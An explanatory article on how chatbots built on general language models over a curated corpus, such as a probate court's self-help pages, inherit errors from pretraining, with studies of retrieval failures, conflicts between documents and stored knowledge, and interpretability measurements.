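# Why chatbots specialised on a curated corpus still inherit errors from the general model beneath them

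## How a specialised chatbot is built on a general model

A specialised chatbot answers questions in one domain from a limited set of approved texts, called its curated corpus. A court may fill the corpus with self-help pages, a church with its catechism, a hospital with treatment guidelines, and a legal publisher with case law. The institution chooses the texts, but it seldom makes the language model that turns them into answers. That model is usually a general model, which a company has trained for no particular domain on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web.

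When a specialised chatbot gets something wrong, the fault may lie in the curated corpus, in the search through it, or in the general model. An error is inherited when something the general model learned from the wider web appears in an answer that should have come only from the corpus. Telling inherited errors apart from the others requires some knowledge of how a general model is built and how much specialisation changes it.

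### What training leaves in the weights

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes text as input and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To write an answer, a program picks one of these words or pieces, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of setting the model's weights. The model receives the beginning of a document and predicts what follows, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the true continuation more probable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, that accurate prediction requires much more than grammar. A model needs the steps of long multiplication to continue a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?", and it needs some representation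 of the people arguing in a forum thread to continue that thread. The model learns facts through this process, without anyone entering them by hand, and stores them in the same weights as skills, styles and opinions.

A model's weights hold tendencies rather than a list of facts that an engineer could open and edit. A model's prior is the answer it favours when it gets a question without a document. Priors vary in quality. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found models recall popular facts better, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason to expect errors on rare ones. It shows that for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, a freshly pretrained model's error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear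 exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A small state's filing deadline is also a largely arbitrary fact.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the usual sequence. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the first model's weights to favour answers that the second model scores highly. The resulting assistant follows instructions and keeps a certain tone, but it still guesses. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always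 guesses outscores one that gives that answer when it is unsure.

Post-training probably replaces little of the pretrained model. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and that later stages only make it easier to reach. They looked for the shortest computer program that, given the pretrained weights, reaches a certain score on a task. Without such a program, none of their three pretrained models solved more than 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, whereas pretraining had used terabytes of text. Their tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction-following, so the result bears on stored facts only indirectly.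 Further evidence from Marks and colleagues is that methods for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable features, when fitted to the pretrained version, usually still work after post-training.

### Instructions, retrieval and fine-tuning

The easiest way to specialise a general model is to give it written instructions. The operator puts a text before every user's question, such as "You are the probate court's assistant. Answer only from the court's pages." The model's context is everything in its input when it answers, including these instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. Instructions make some continuations more probable and others less so, but they cannot remove anything from the weights. A model told to disregard the web still produces its answer with weights learned partly from web text.

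Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), adds the approved texts to the general model's context. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline built to a common industry pattern. A program splits the documents into chunks. An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, with similar lists for chunks of similar meaning, and the system stores the lists in an index. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and fetches the chunks whose numbers are closest. Another model reranks these chunks against the question. The general model then receives the question with the best few chunks and generates the answer.

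*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), an audit of legal research tools, compares answering without retrieval to a closed-book exam and answering with it to an open-book exam. Without documents, a model asked for the year of an obscure case has only its prior to go on. With the case record in its context, it can copy the date. Retrieval helps, but it doesn't change the model's weights, and the general model still generates every word, including the words that connect one retrieved fact to the next.

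In newer systems, the general model also helps run the search. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agentic retrieval, describes a loop in which the model issues a query, receives passages, and then either searches again or answers. This helps with questions whose second part depends on the answer to the first. It also means that the model's assumptions can influence the search, which a separate program used to handle.

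Fine-tuning is the only one of these methods that changes the weights. The operator continues training the model on a smaller set of material, either question-and-answer pairs from the domain, which show it what a good reply looks like, or the raw texts, on which it is trained to predict what comes next, as in pretraining. Because adjusting billions of weights is expensive, many operators use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For example, a block of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds some 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin blocks, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so that the model computes with W + BA. Training adjusts only A and B, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the usual share at under 1%. LoRA leaves all the pretrained weights unchanged. Full fine-tuning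 does alter them, but it also starts from them, and nothing in the procedure erases what the model learned in pretraining.

An institution that describes its chatbot as "trained on our documents" may have done any of these things, or a mixture. Often it hasn't trained a model at all and means that the chatbot searches the documents. The Alaska Court System, for example, says in its *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that the chatbot only knows about Alaska probate. Such a claim can be true of the pages an assistant searches, but not of a general model that reads them.

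### One question, five ways to go wrong

Take an invented probate court in an invented state. A user types: "My mother died last month. She had $30,000 in the bank and no house. How long must I wait before I can collect the money, and what do I bring to the bank?" One of the court's self-help pages contains this passage:

> An heir may collect the personal property of a person who has died if the estate holds no land and is worth $40,000 or less. The heir must wait 45 days after the death and then sign an affidavit.

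Suppose also that most web text about small estates concerns other states, where the wait is 30 days, so the general model's prior is 30 days.

If everything works, the search returns the passage, the system pastes it into the context, and the model answers that the user must wait 45 days and then sign an affidavit, and that the court's pages do not cover what the bank will ask for. This answer is faithful, meaning that it matches the supplied source.

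A faithful answer can still be false if the corpus is wrong. If the legislature lengthened the wait to 60 days in July and nobody updated the court's page, the answer "45 days" matches the page but is false, and the error is the court's rather than the general model's. A model that picked up the new law from a news site might answer "60 days". That would be true but unfaithful, and a user who followed the link would find 45 days. Magesh and colleagues score correctness and grounding in sources separately, and they count an answer as a hallucination if it is false or if it cites a source that does not support it. Kalai and colleagues use the word only for plausible falsehoods. By their definition "60 days" is not a hallucination, so hallucination rates from different studies should be reported with the definitions used.

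The search can also miss the passage. In an example from Leung and colleagues, a user asks why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, but the retriever ranks the chunk with the answer too low because it refers only to "the country". The probate page could fail in the same way if the splitting program cut it after the first sentence, leaving "The heir must wait 45 days" in a chunk that never mentions small estates. The general model usually has no part in this kind of failure unless it writes the queries. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) separates cases where a sound query fails to retrieve the evidence from cases where flawed reasoning, such as an unsupported assumption, misdirects the search. If a model searches for "30-day small estate affidavit", its prior is already in the query, and missing the passage as a result is also an inherited error.

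The remaining sources of error arise after the passages have reached the model, and each can come from what the model learned in general training. The simplest is contradiction, where the assistant answers "30 days" even though a passage in its context gives "45 days". Here the model has followed its prior in a conflict, which is a case where the context gives one answer and the prior gives another.

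The general model can fill gaps in the corpus even when the two don't conflict. For example, the court's pages don't cover what to bring to the bank, but the assistant tells the user to bring a certified death certificate and photo identification. That may well be good advice, but it does not come from the court. Supplying documents seems to encourage this. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models from that year on questions with and without retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of the questions without documents and 52% with them, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro the figure fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that fall is welcome because the passages often contained the answer, but when they did not, the models still gave wrong answers in many cases instead of declining.

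The same paper distinguishes gap-filling from the other failures by checking whether the context is sufficient, meaning that a plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it, true or not. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A model that answers despite insufficient context has filled a gap, while one that gives an unfaithful answer despite sufficient context has either contradicted the passage or misread it.

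Misreading is the hardest of these errors to spot. In law, "personal property" means everything except land, including bank accounts, but in everyday writing it suggests furniture and jewellery. An assistant that reads the passage in the everyday sense might tell the user that the affidavit does not cover bank accounts and that the estate needs a full court case, while still getting the 45 days right and linking to the correct page. Habits from general training affect more than vocabulary. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes work from 2023 in which models asked to judge whether a statement followed from a given premise sometimes relied on whether the statement had appeared in their training data. Some misreadings, though, are simple confusion. In one example from Leung and colleagues, the model is asked for the sentences of two defendants and gives one man's prison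 term and the other's right to appeal.

Leung and colleagues' pipeline got 832 of 3,108 English questions wrong, and an automatic classifier attributed 29.7% of the errors to chunking, 31.5% to retrieval, 7.1% to reranking and 32.7% to the generating model. It attributed 178 errors to misinterpretation and only 4 to reliance on the model's own knowledge. The last figure may be so low because the questions concerned particular companies, court judgments and hospital records about which the model was unlikely to have learned anything. Such errors could be more common in a probate court's chatbot, because the web is full of probate advice. The classifier is also rough. It agreed with human annotators on the responsible stage in 57.8% of cases and on the exact type of error in 40.3%. With better chunking and more passages per question, total errors fell to 534, but those attributed to the generating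 model rose from 272 to 288, so better search alone did not make the model interpret passages more accurately.

### Two tests of inheritance

Suppose the probate assistant has answered "30 days". One way to find out whether that answer came from the general model is to ask that model the same question with no court pages and no search. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses such closed-book questions to test what models have stored in their weights.

 

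*Blind Men and the Elephant* gives the model only the question and uses a second model to grade whether the reply contains all, some or none of the verified answers. If the model beneath the probate chatbot also answers 30 days without the corpus, and does so every time, the chatbot probably inherited that answer. A single match is weaker evidence, because a model's answers can vary. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for a person's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, so the underlying model may have no consistent answer for a chatbot to inherit.

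This test can miss inherited errors in several ways. A model may decline the bare question, which leaves its prior unknown, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did with every question in the experiment by Joren and colleagues. Models also encode facts that they do not express. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared what models encode with what they express and found an average relative gap of 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. A retrieved passage may elicit something that the bare question does not. One question in the set that Joren and colleagues analysed asks which role an actress from a certain film played in a television series. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to take a name from the documents and the role from memory. Without the passages, it might have failed because it lacked the name, and the test would have suggested that its memory played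 no part in the answer. The test also cannot detect misreading, because it gives the model no passage to read.

The other test gives the same instructions, passages and question to a different general model. If the new model answers "45 days", the error of "30 days" came from the first model, not from the corpus or the search. The test does not show why the first model failed, because the new model may have a different prior, or the same prior and more skill at following a text.

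General models share many of their errors, so an error that persists after a tester swaps one model for another may still come from the models rather than the documents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. On a second set, with 349 models, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies, which a tester would be most likely to pick. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and lists overlapping training data among the possible reasons. Two models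 trained on the same web pages about 30-day waits may both answer "30 days" even when given the court's passage.

Testing a different model also requires control over the text it receives. In an agentic system, a new model writes new queries and gets new passages, so the tester has to save the original passages and supply them by hand. Outsiders can rarely do this with a commercial product. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents the legal tools had retrieved, but not which pieces of text had reached the model. For many errors, they could name contributing causes but could not isolate a single point of failure.

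## Theory and measurements inside models: why the general model persists

### Trillions of words against a few million

The simplest reason to expect a general model's habits to survive specialisation is that they come from far more text. TinyLlama, a small research model, was trained on about 3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). A court's self-help pages might contain 3 million words, or about 4 million tokens, which would make the general training text about 750,000 times larger.

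That ratio proves little on its own, because nearly all of the 3 trillion tokens have nothing to do with small estates. The relevant comparison is between the court's pages and the part of the web that discusses waiting periods, which is far smaller than the full 3 trillion tokens and hard to count. The order of training also matters. Training adjusts the weights to fit the current text, starting from where earlier text left them, rather than averaging over everything the model has processed. The last text therefore has an advantage, since no later text changes the weights again. An operator can also train on the same pages several times.

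In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model with 8 billion weights, each on 10,000 short documents that presented one false statement as true. At the lengths they requested, that is roughly 3 million words per statement. After fine-tuning, the internal activity of each copy no longer marked its statement as false. Three million words can therefore be more than enough to produce this change when they all concern one point. A court's corpus may be about the same size, but it covers thousands of points, and the 45-day wait may appear on only two or three pages.

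With retrieval, the ratio hardly applies. The model never trains on the court's pages and sees them only as text in its context, where one clear sentence can be enough to override the prior. The result then depends on how strong a prior pretraining left on the particular question, which the total number of tokens doesn't measure.

### Whether defects pass down

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gave general models the name "foundation models" and argued broadly that systems built on them inherit their flaws. The Stanford report observed that almost all leading language systems of the time were adapted from a few models, such as BERT and T5. Improvements and flaws in a shared model both reach every system built on it. These models also develop abilities in training that nobody designed, which makes flaws hard to find before the model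 spreads. The abstract describes defects as "inherited by all the adapted models downstream", while the introduction says only that AI systems "might inherit the same problematic biases". Both claims rest on reasoning about how companies adapt models, not on measurements of the same flaw before and after adaptation.

Later tests support a weaker claim. Steed et al. (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reduced bias in pretrained models before fine-tuning them on two classification tasks, but this did little to make the resulting classifiers less discriminatory. Bias in the fine-tuning data better explained the remaining disparities. Pretraining still had some effect, because simple changes to how often certain words appeared together in the fine-tuning data did not work on pretrained models. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) also reports that fine-tuning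 can overwrite part of a pretrained model's bias. A review, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), puts more weight on the base model, concluding that biases tend to carry over into fine-tuned models and that reducing them beforehand helps.

These results concern fine-tuning. In contrast, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* reports that the biases of pretrained models such as Mistral carry over when the models receive only instructions or examples in the prompt. This isn't surprising, since a prompt doesn't change the weights. Prompting is also a closer comparison than fine-tuning for a chatbot that works by retrieval.

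Some errors would remain even without inheritance. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that for any collection of models a computer could list, there is a computable set of correct answers on which every model makes a mistake. This would include a model trained only on court pages.

### Whether fine-tuned models spring back

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour when it is trained further. They call this tendency elasticity.

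Their theory treats a model as a compression program. A model that gives high probability to the words that actually come next can store a text in fewer bits, so the amount of compression measures how well the model fits the text. Take a model fitted to a large dataset, D₁, which stands for pretraining, and a much smaller one, D₂, which stands for fine-tuning. Then add a little of some third dataset. According to the theorem, the fit to both D₁ and D₂ gets worse, but the fit to D₂ worsens faster, by a factor of the order of |D₁|/|D₂|, the ratio of their sizes. The authors compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both springs, and the stiff one barely stretches while the weak one gives way:

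F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i and corresponds to a spring's stiffness. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the dataset. ΔKL is the change in that divergence and corresponds to the spring's stretch. F is the same for every dataset. With a ratio of 750,000 to 1, a disturbance that moved the model one unit away from its pretraining text would move it 750,000 units away from the court's pages.

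In one of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower training loss, meaning a smaller prediction error, in all 27 comparisons. The widest gap was 0.227 against 0.323 and the narrowest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. These results fit the theory, but a lower loss could also mean that the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers.

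In the other, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the first kind of example started out better but declined faster in the second round. The decline then levelled off, which they interpret as the model nearing its pretrained state. The initial decline was steeper in larger models, up to 7 billion weights, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

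The theory has the same weakness as the raw ratio. It ignores the order of training and treats the model as if it had fitted all the datasets at once, each weighted by its size. Taken literally, it implies that a few thousand examples would barely affect a model trained on trillions of tokens, yet in these experiments they were enough to change how the models wrote. The paper also acknowledges that an assumption about the statistical shape of the datasets still needs checking, and that no tests covered the whole of pretraining and post-training. The rebound experiments measured tone and safety, and a stored fact such as a filing deadline may behave differently.

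A more recent theory explains the fast fall without any special pull towards pretraining. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how the probability of a desired kind of answer, s, changes with each step of fine-tuning. One term in their equation, the rebound force, works against whatever the model currently does. In its simplest form it is:

−s × Σp² + (1 − s) × Σq²

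The p's are the model's next-word probabilities within desired answers, and the q's are those within undesired ones. Each sum is largest when the model has a single stock phrasing. The term is negative when s is close to 1, which pushes the desired behaviour down, and positive when s is close to 0, which pushes it up, so a model that has learned bad behaviour should also be easy to shift towards the desired behaviour. The expression does not include the size of the pretraining dataset. Huang and colleagues also found that models which had lost a trained behaviour relearned it faster than they had first learned it, which would not have happened if they had simply returned to their pretrained state.

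Reversion happens only with further training, so a model that a court fine-tunes once and then leaves alone should not drift. Yearly updates might weaken the effects of earlier rounds. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on Ji and colleagues, proposes that the examples furthest from what the model already predicts do the most to trigger reversion. The court's own fine-tuning also comes after the vendor's post-training, so it could weaken habits the court wants to keep, such as declining a question that the pages don't cover.

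### Weighing a document against a prior

Retrieval leaves the weights alone, so it needs a different account. Probability theory offers a simple one, which expresses the prior as odds:

odds with the document = prior odds × weight of the document

The weight is how many times more probable such a document would be if its answer were right than if the other answer were. Suppose the model beneath the probate chatbot gives odds of 99 to 1 for "30 days" over "45 days", and the court's page, which says 45, has a weight of 20. The page cuts the odds for "30 days" to 99/20, or 4.95 to 1, which is a probability of about 83%. The chatbot would still usually give the wrong answer, even with the right one in its context. If the starting odds had been only 3 to 1, the same page would have cut them to 0.15 to 1, or about 13%.

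| Prior odds for "30 days" | Weight of documents for "45 days" | Resulting odds for "30 days" | Probability of "30 days" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 0.15 to 1 | 13% |
| 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 99 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 4.95 to 1 | 83% |
| 99 to 1 | 400 to 1 (two independent documents) | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |

The last row assumes that the two documents are independent, so a second copy of the same court page would add little. The percentages also assume that the program picks words in proportion to their probability. A program that always picks the most probable word would answer "30 days" every time in the third row and never in the first.

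Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6 and that of 20 is about 3.0, which leaves 1.6 in favour of the wrong answer. Researchers therefore often describe a conflict in log-odds, with the prior and the document adding to opposite sides.

Real models only approximate this rule. Training does not guarantee that a language model's next-word probabilities with a document in the context will be consistent with those without it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 450 questions about mostly stable facts. Each question came with a sentence that contradicted the correct answer, and the study used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for the strength of the prior. When a model had given its answer before it received the sentence, the odds of following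 the sentence fell by 31 to 40% for each unit step on a logarithmic scale of page views, which is the direction the rule predicts.

Other results in the same study fit less well. When the contradicting sentence came with the question from the start, popularity made little difference for four of the five models. Telling a model to use only the document, or to use its own knowledge, also changed the outcome greatly, even when the fact and the document stayed the same. The weight of a page therefore depends on the instructions around it and on what the model has already written in the conversation, rather than being fixed at 20 to 1.

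### Where memory and document meet inside the model

The way a model computes its answer roughly resembles the sum of log-odds. Most current general models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model keeps a list of numbers for each word in the input, and each layer adds to those numbers. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward network then transforms the numbers at each position. Earlier research identified these feed-forward networks as a main store of facts. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next word, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds between those words. One part of the network can raise the score of "45" while another raises the score of "30".

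Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked for these parts. They chose countries whose capitals a model already named correctly, put a false sentence such as "The capital of France is Rome" in the context, and asked for the capital. They then switched off components of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1,200 attention heads, to see which ones the answer depended on.

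Early feed-forward networks mattered because they added information to the representation of words such as "France". In the middle and later layers, attention heads carried first the question and then an answer to the position where the next word would appear. Some of these heads mostly fetched the capital stored in the model, and others mostly fetched the capital given in the context. Jin and colleagues call them memory heads and context heads, and locate the conflict at the point where their outputs combine.

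Disabling heads tests their causal role. Across eight models with up to 13 billion weights, disabling the heads that worked against the context raised the average share of answers that matched the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Disabling the heads that worked against memory raised the share that matched memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. Both answers were available in the same model, and disabling a limited set of heads could change which one it gave. The heads identified using capital cities also worked for other relations, such as official languages. However, they may have other functions, and the paper leaves open how disabling them affects a model's general ability.

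Presentation also mattered. Llama2-7B followed the context in 53.7% of cases when the false capital came in a single sentence, but in only 4.0% when it came in a longer passage. For GPT-2 XL the rate rose from 40.8% to 52.8%, so longer passages do not always make a model less likely to follow the context.

In another of their experiments, the context contained one sentence with the true capital and one with a false capital. GPT-2 XL chose the answer that matched its memory 97.6% of the time, but it copied that answer from the sentence that agreed instead of recalling it. Suppose the probate chatbot's search returns an outdated court page with a 30-day wait alongside the current page with a 45-day wait. A model whose memory favours 30 days might copy from the old page in the same way, and its citation would look sound.

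Questions about capitals allow a controlled experiment, but chatbots usually write longer answers. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied whole responses from Llama2-7B to questions and other tasks with retrieved text. Human annotators had marked the responses that contradicted the text or went beyond it, which the paper counts as hallucinations. *ReDeEP* introduces one score for the model's use of context and another for its use of stored knowledge. The context score measures how similar the model's writing is to the tenth of the supplied text that an attention head attends to most. The stored-knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's probabilities for the next word.

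In hallucinated responses, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads had lower context scores on average than in truthful ones, and the late feed-forward networks had higher stored-knowledge scores. The heads most strongly linked to hallucination tended to be those that copy words from the context. They sometimes failed to attend to the relevant text, but more often they attended to it and the model lost the information later. The late networks added less when the model had already learned the right answer, presumably because its stored knowledge then matched the passage.

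Sun and colleagues tested the causal link by adding noise to the copying heads and amplifying the late feed-forward networks. Both changes made truthful responses less probable, and by more than the same changes to other components. They also combined the two scores into a detector. For three Llama models, a randomly chosen hallucinated response had a 73 to 82% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen truthful one from the same dataset, where guessing would give 50%. The detector therefore does better than chance, but the scores of hallucinated and truthful responses overlap a lot. Sun and colleagues describe the two underlying scores as proxies. The stored-knowledge score seems especially loose, because a network that adjusts grammar or style would raise it too.

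The two papers disagree about where stored knowledge enters. Sun and colleagues attribute it to late feed-forward networks, but Jin and colleagues found little or no effect when they switched those networks off, and they trace the stored answer to attention heads. Different methods may explain part of the disagreement, because switching a component off tests whether an answer needs it, while amplifying it tests whether too much of it does harm. The name of a capital city may also take a different route through the model from a paragraph of advice. Both papers find that the document's answer and the stored answer take partly separate routes, so putting a document in the context does not shut down the route from memory.

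### A false fact that still registers as false

Sutradhar and Roger provide evidence from newer models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They wanted to train a model to treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as true, which would help researchers test how models behave under false assumptions. For comparison, they also gave tagged false statements to models without this training, and those results matter most for a chatbot that receives documents in its context.

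A model's answer alone cannot show whether the model treats a statement as true or only goes along with it. The researchers therefore used the Jacobian lens, a method for reading a model's intermediate activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the method in July 2026. Partway through a transformer, the list of numbers the model is computing is not yet in a form that its final step can turn into words. For each layer, the lens uses a matrix that approximates how a small change in the list at that layer would change the list at the end. Multiplying the layer's list by this matrix gives an estimate of its effect on the final list. The model's final step then converts the estimate into a ranking of words, including words that never appear in the answer.

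Sutradhar and Roger applied the lens at the end of the tagged statement, before the user's question. At each layer, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked words had meanings such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". They included Chinese words because the rankings for this model, Qwen3-8B, tend to contain both English and Chinese. Across layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36, the model without fine-tuning averaged 0.534 such words per list after a false statement and 0.007 after a true one. The researchers had also fine-tuned copies of the model, each on 10,000 documents about one false statement. These copies averaged 0.006 on their own statement and 0.324 on the statements used for other copies.

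The stored knowledge thus remained in place despite the false statement in the prompt, and it was active while the model processed the prompt. The model still sometimes used the statement. In one test on 80 false facts, the untrained model went along with them in 30% of its responses, and in most of those it named the prompt as the source. A probate chatbot that replied "According to the court's page, the wait is 45 days" would be working as intended, regardless of what the lens showed. Objections from the user had a stronger effect. The untrained model asserted a false fact and kept to it through two objections in only 0.6% of conversations. A chatbot might similarly give up a correct court rule when a user insists on 30 days, although this test used false statements and did not instruct the model to follow a document.

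None of these measurements gives an error rate for a chatbot in use. The lens counts words in an intermediate ranking, and the model may still write the supplied answer. The researchers also chose false statements, many of them obviously false, such as the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. A model probably has a much weaker prior about a small state's probate rules. The lens results come mainly from the model with 8 billion weights, and the researchers expect more capable models to have stronger priors.

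The readout was also a poor guide to individual facts. In the model fine-tuned to accept tagged statements, the rank correlation between a statement's falsity score and how often the model kept to it through two objections was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, so the model gave up statements with higher falsity scores more readily. The untrained model gave up almost every statement, so the researchers could not calculate a correlation for it.

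## Experiments that set supplied documents against the model's memory

To measure how often a model's memory overrides a document, researchers pick a question the model can answer from memory, supply a document with a different answer, and count how often the model gives each answer. In most of these experiments the researchers have falsified the document, so the model's memory is right. A court's chatbot is usually in the opposite situation, because the court's page is probably right and the model's memory may come from another state's law. A model that follows false documents 99% of the time seems too easily misled in an experiment, but the same tendency would be useful to the court.

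### From swapped names to fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names in passages. In a passage reporting that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

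They fine-tuned one version of T5, a Google language model, on each of two sets of questions with passages, and tested each version only on questions it had answered correctly before the swap. The version trained on Natural Questions, a general set, still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the version trained on NewsQA, a set about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. Jeripity Venkata later summarised the study as finding that models ignored the document about 47% of the time. In many other cases the answer matched neither the altered passage nor the original answer. When an altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" (Spanish for "the crazy chicken"), the model answered "the oiled bird".

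Much of this reliance on memory seems to have come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The researchers measured it with a memorisation ratio, the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and swapped-in answers. For a model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from its own fine-tuning set, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not occur in that set. The ratio on familiar questions also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million weights to at least 50% at 11 billion. Training with poor search results raised the ratio too, presumably because a model that often gets passages without the answer learns to answer without them. By contrast, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that a model trained with many passages per question had a ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5%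 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names in a passage left clues to the original answer. Given a passage that called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." They therefore had ChatGPT write a whole new passage in support of each rival answer. For example, when a model answered from memory that Demis Hassabis was chief scientist at Google DeepMind, ChatGPT wrote a passage in support of Jeff Dean. They also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading a passage that agreed with it, since its remembered answer was evidently not firm.

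With these fluent passages, the eight models mostly answered from the passages rather than from their priors. Jeripity Venkata puts the rate at about 96% for a single passage. When two passages opposed the prior and none supported it, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 3.7%, and the eight models ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. Those figures are for PopQA, a set of short factual questions built from Wikidata. On yes-or-no questions that needed several steps of reasoning, the ratio for one small model, Vicuna-7B, reached 44.9%.

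The same models behaved very differently when one passage agreed with the prior. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT kept its prior in 43.0% of cases and GPT-4 in 65.4%, rising to 80% for GPT-4 on questions about the best-known subjects. GPT-4 kept its prior in 50.3% of cases even when two passages opposed it and one agreed. The order of the passages also affected some models. Llama2-7B kept its prior in 33.3% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 82.8% when it came last.

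A model rarely answers from memory when a supplied document contradicts it, but it can often do so when the context also contains a little support for the remembered answer, such as an outdated page left in the corpus.

### Keeping a wrong prior and adopting a wrong document

The error that matters most to a court is keeping a wrong answer from memory when the document is right, and an experiment that uses only false documents cannot detect it. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both this error and the opposite one, abandoning a correct answer when the document is wrong. The researchers collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, years, names and places. Each model answered every question without a document, then with the true document, and then with versions in which the researchers had changed the answer by different amounts.

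| Model | Prior right, document wrong: kept prior | Prior right, document wrong: followed document | Document right, prior wrong: kept prior | Document right, prior wrong: followed document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 4.2% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 4.1% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 4.1% | 79.3% |

The remaining answers matched neither the prior nor the document. The six models tested kept a wrong prior answer despite a correct document in 4% to 7% of cases. Five of them more often gave answers that matched neither source, with Llama 3 the highest at 16.6%. A court that sees a wrong answer despite a correct page in the context should therefore not assume that the general model's prior caused it.

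The 4% figure also mixes strong priors with guesses. GPT-4o answered only 8.8% of the news questions correctly without a document, so it had little knowledge about most of them. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its answer without a document. For every 10-percentage-point increase in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. A model that is confident and wrong about small estates is therefore likely to override the court's page more often than the average suggests.

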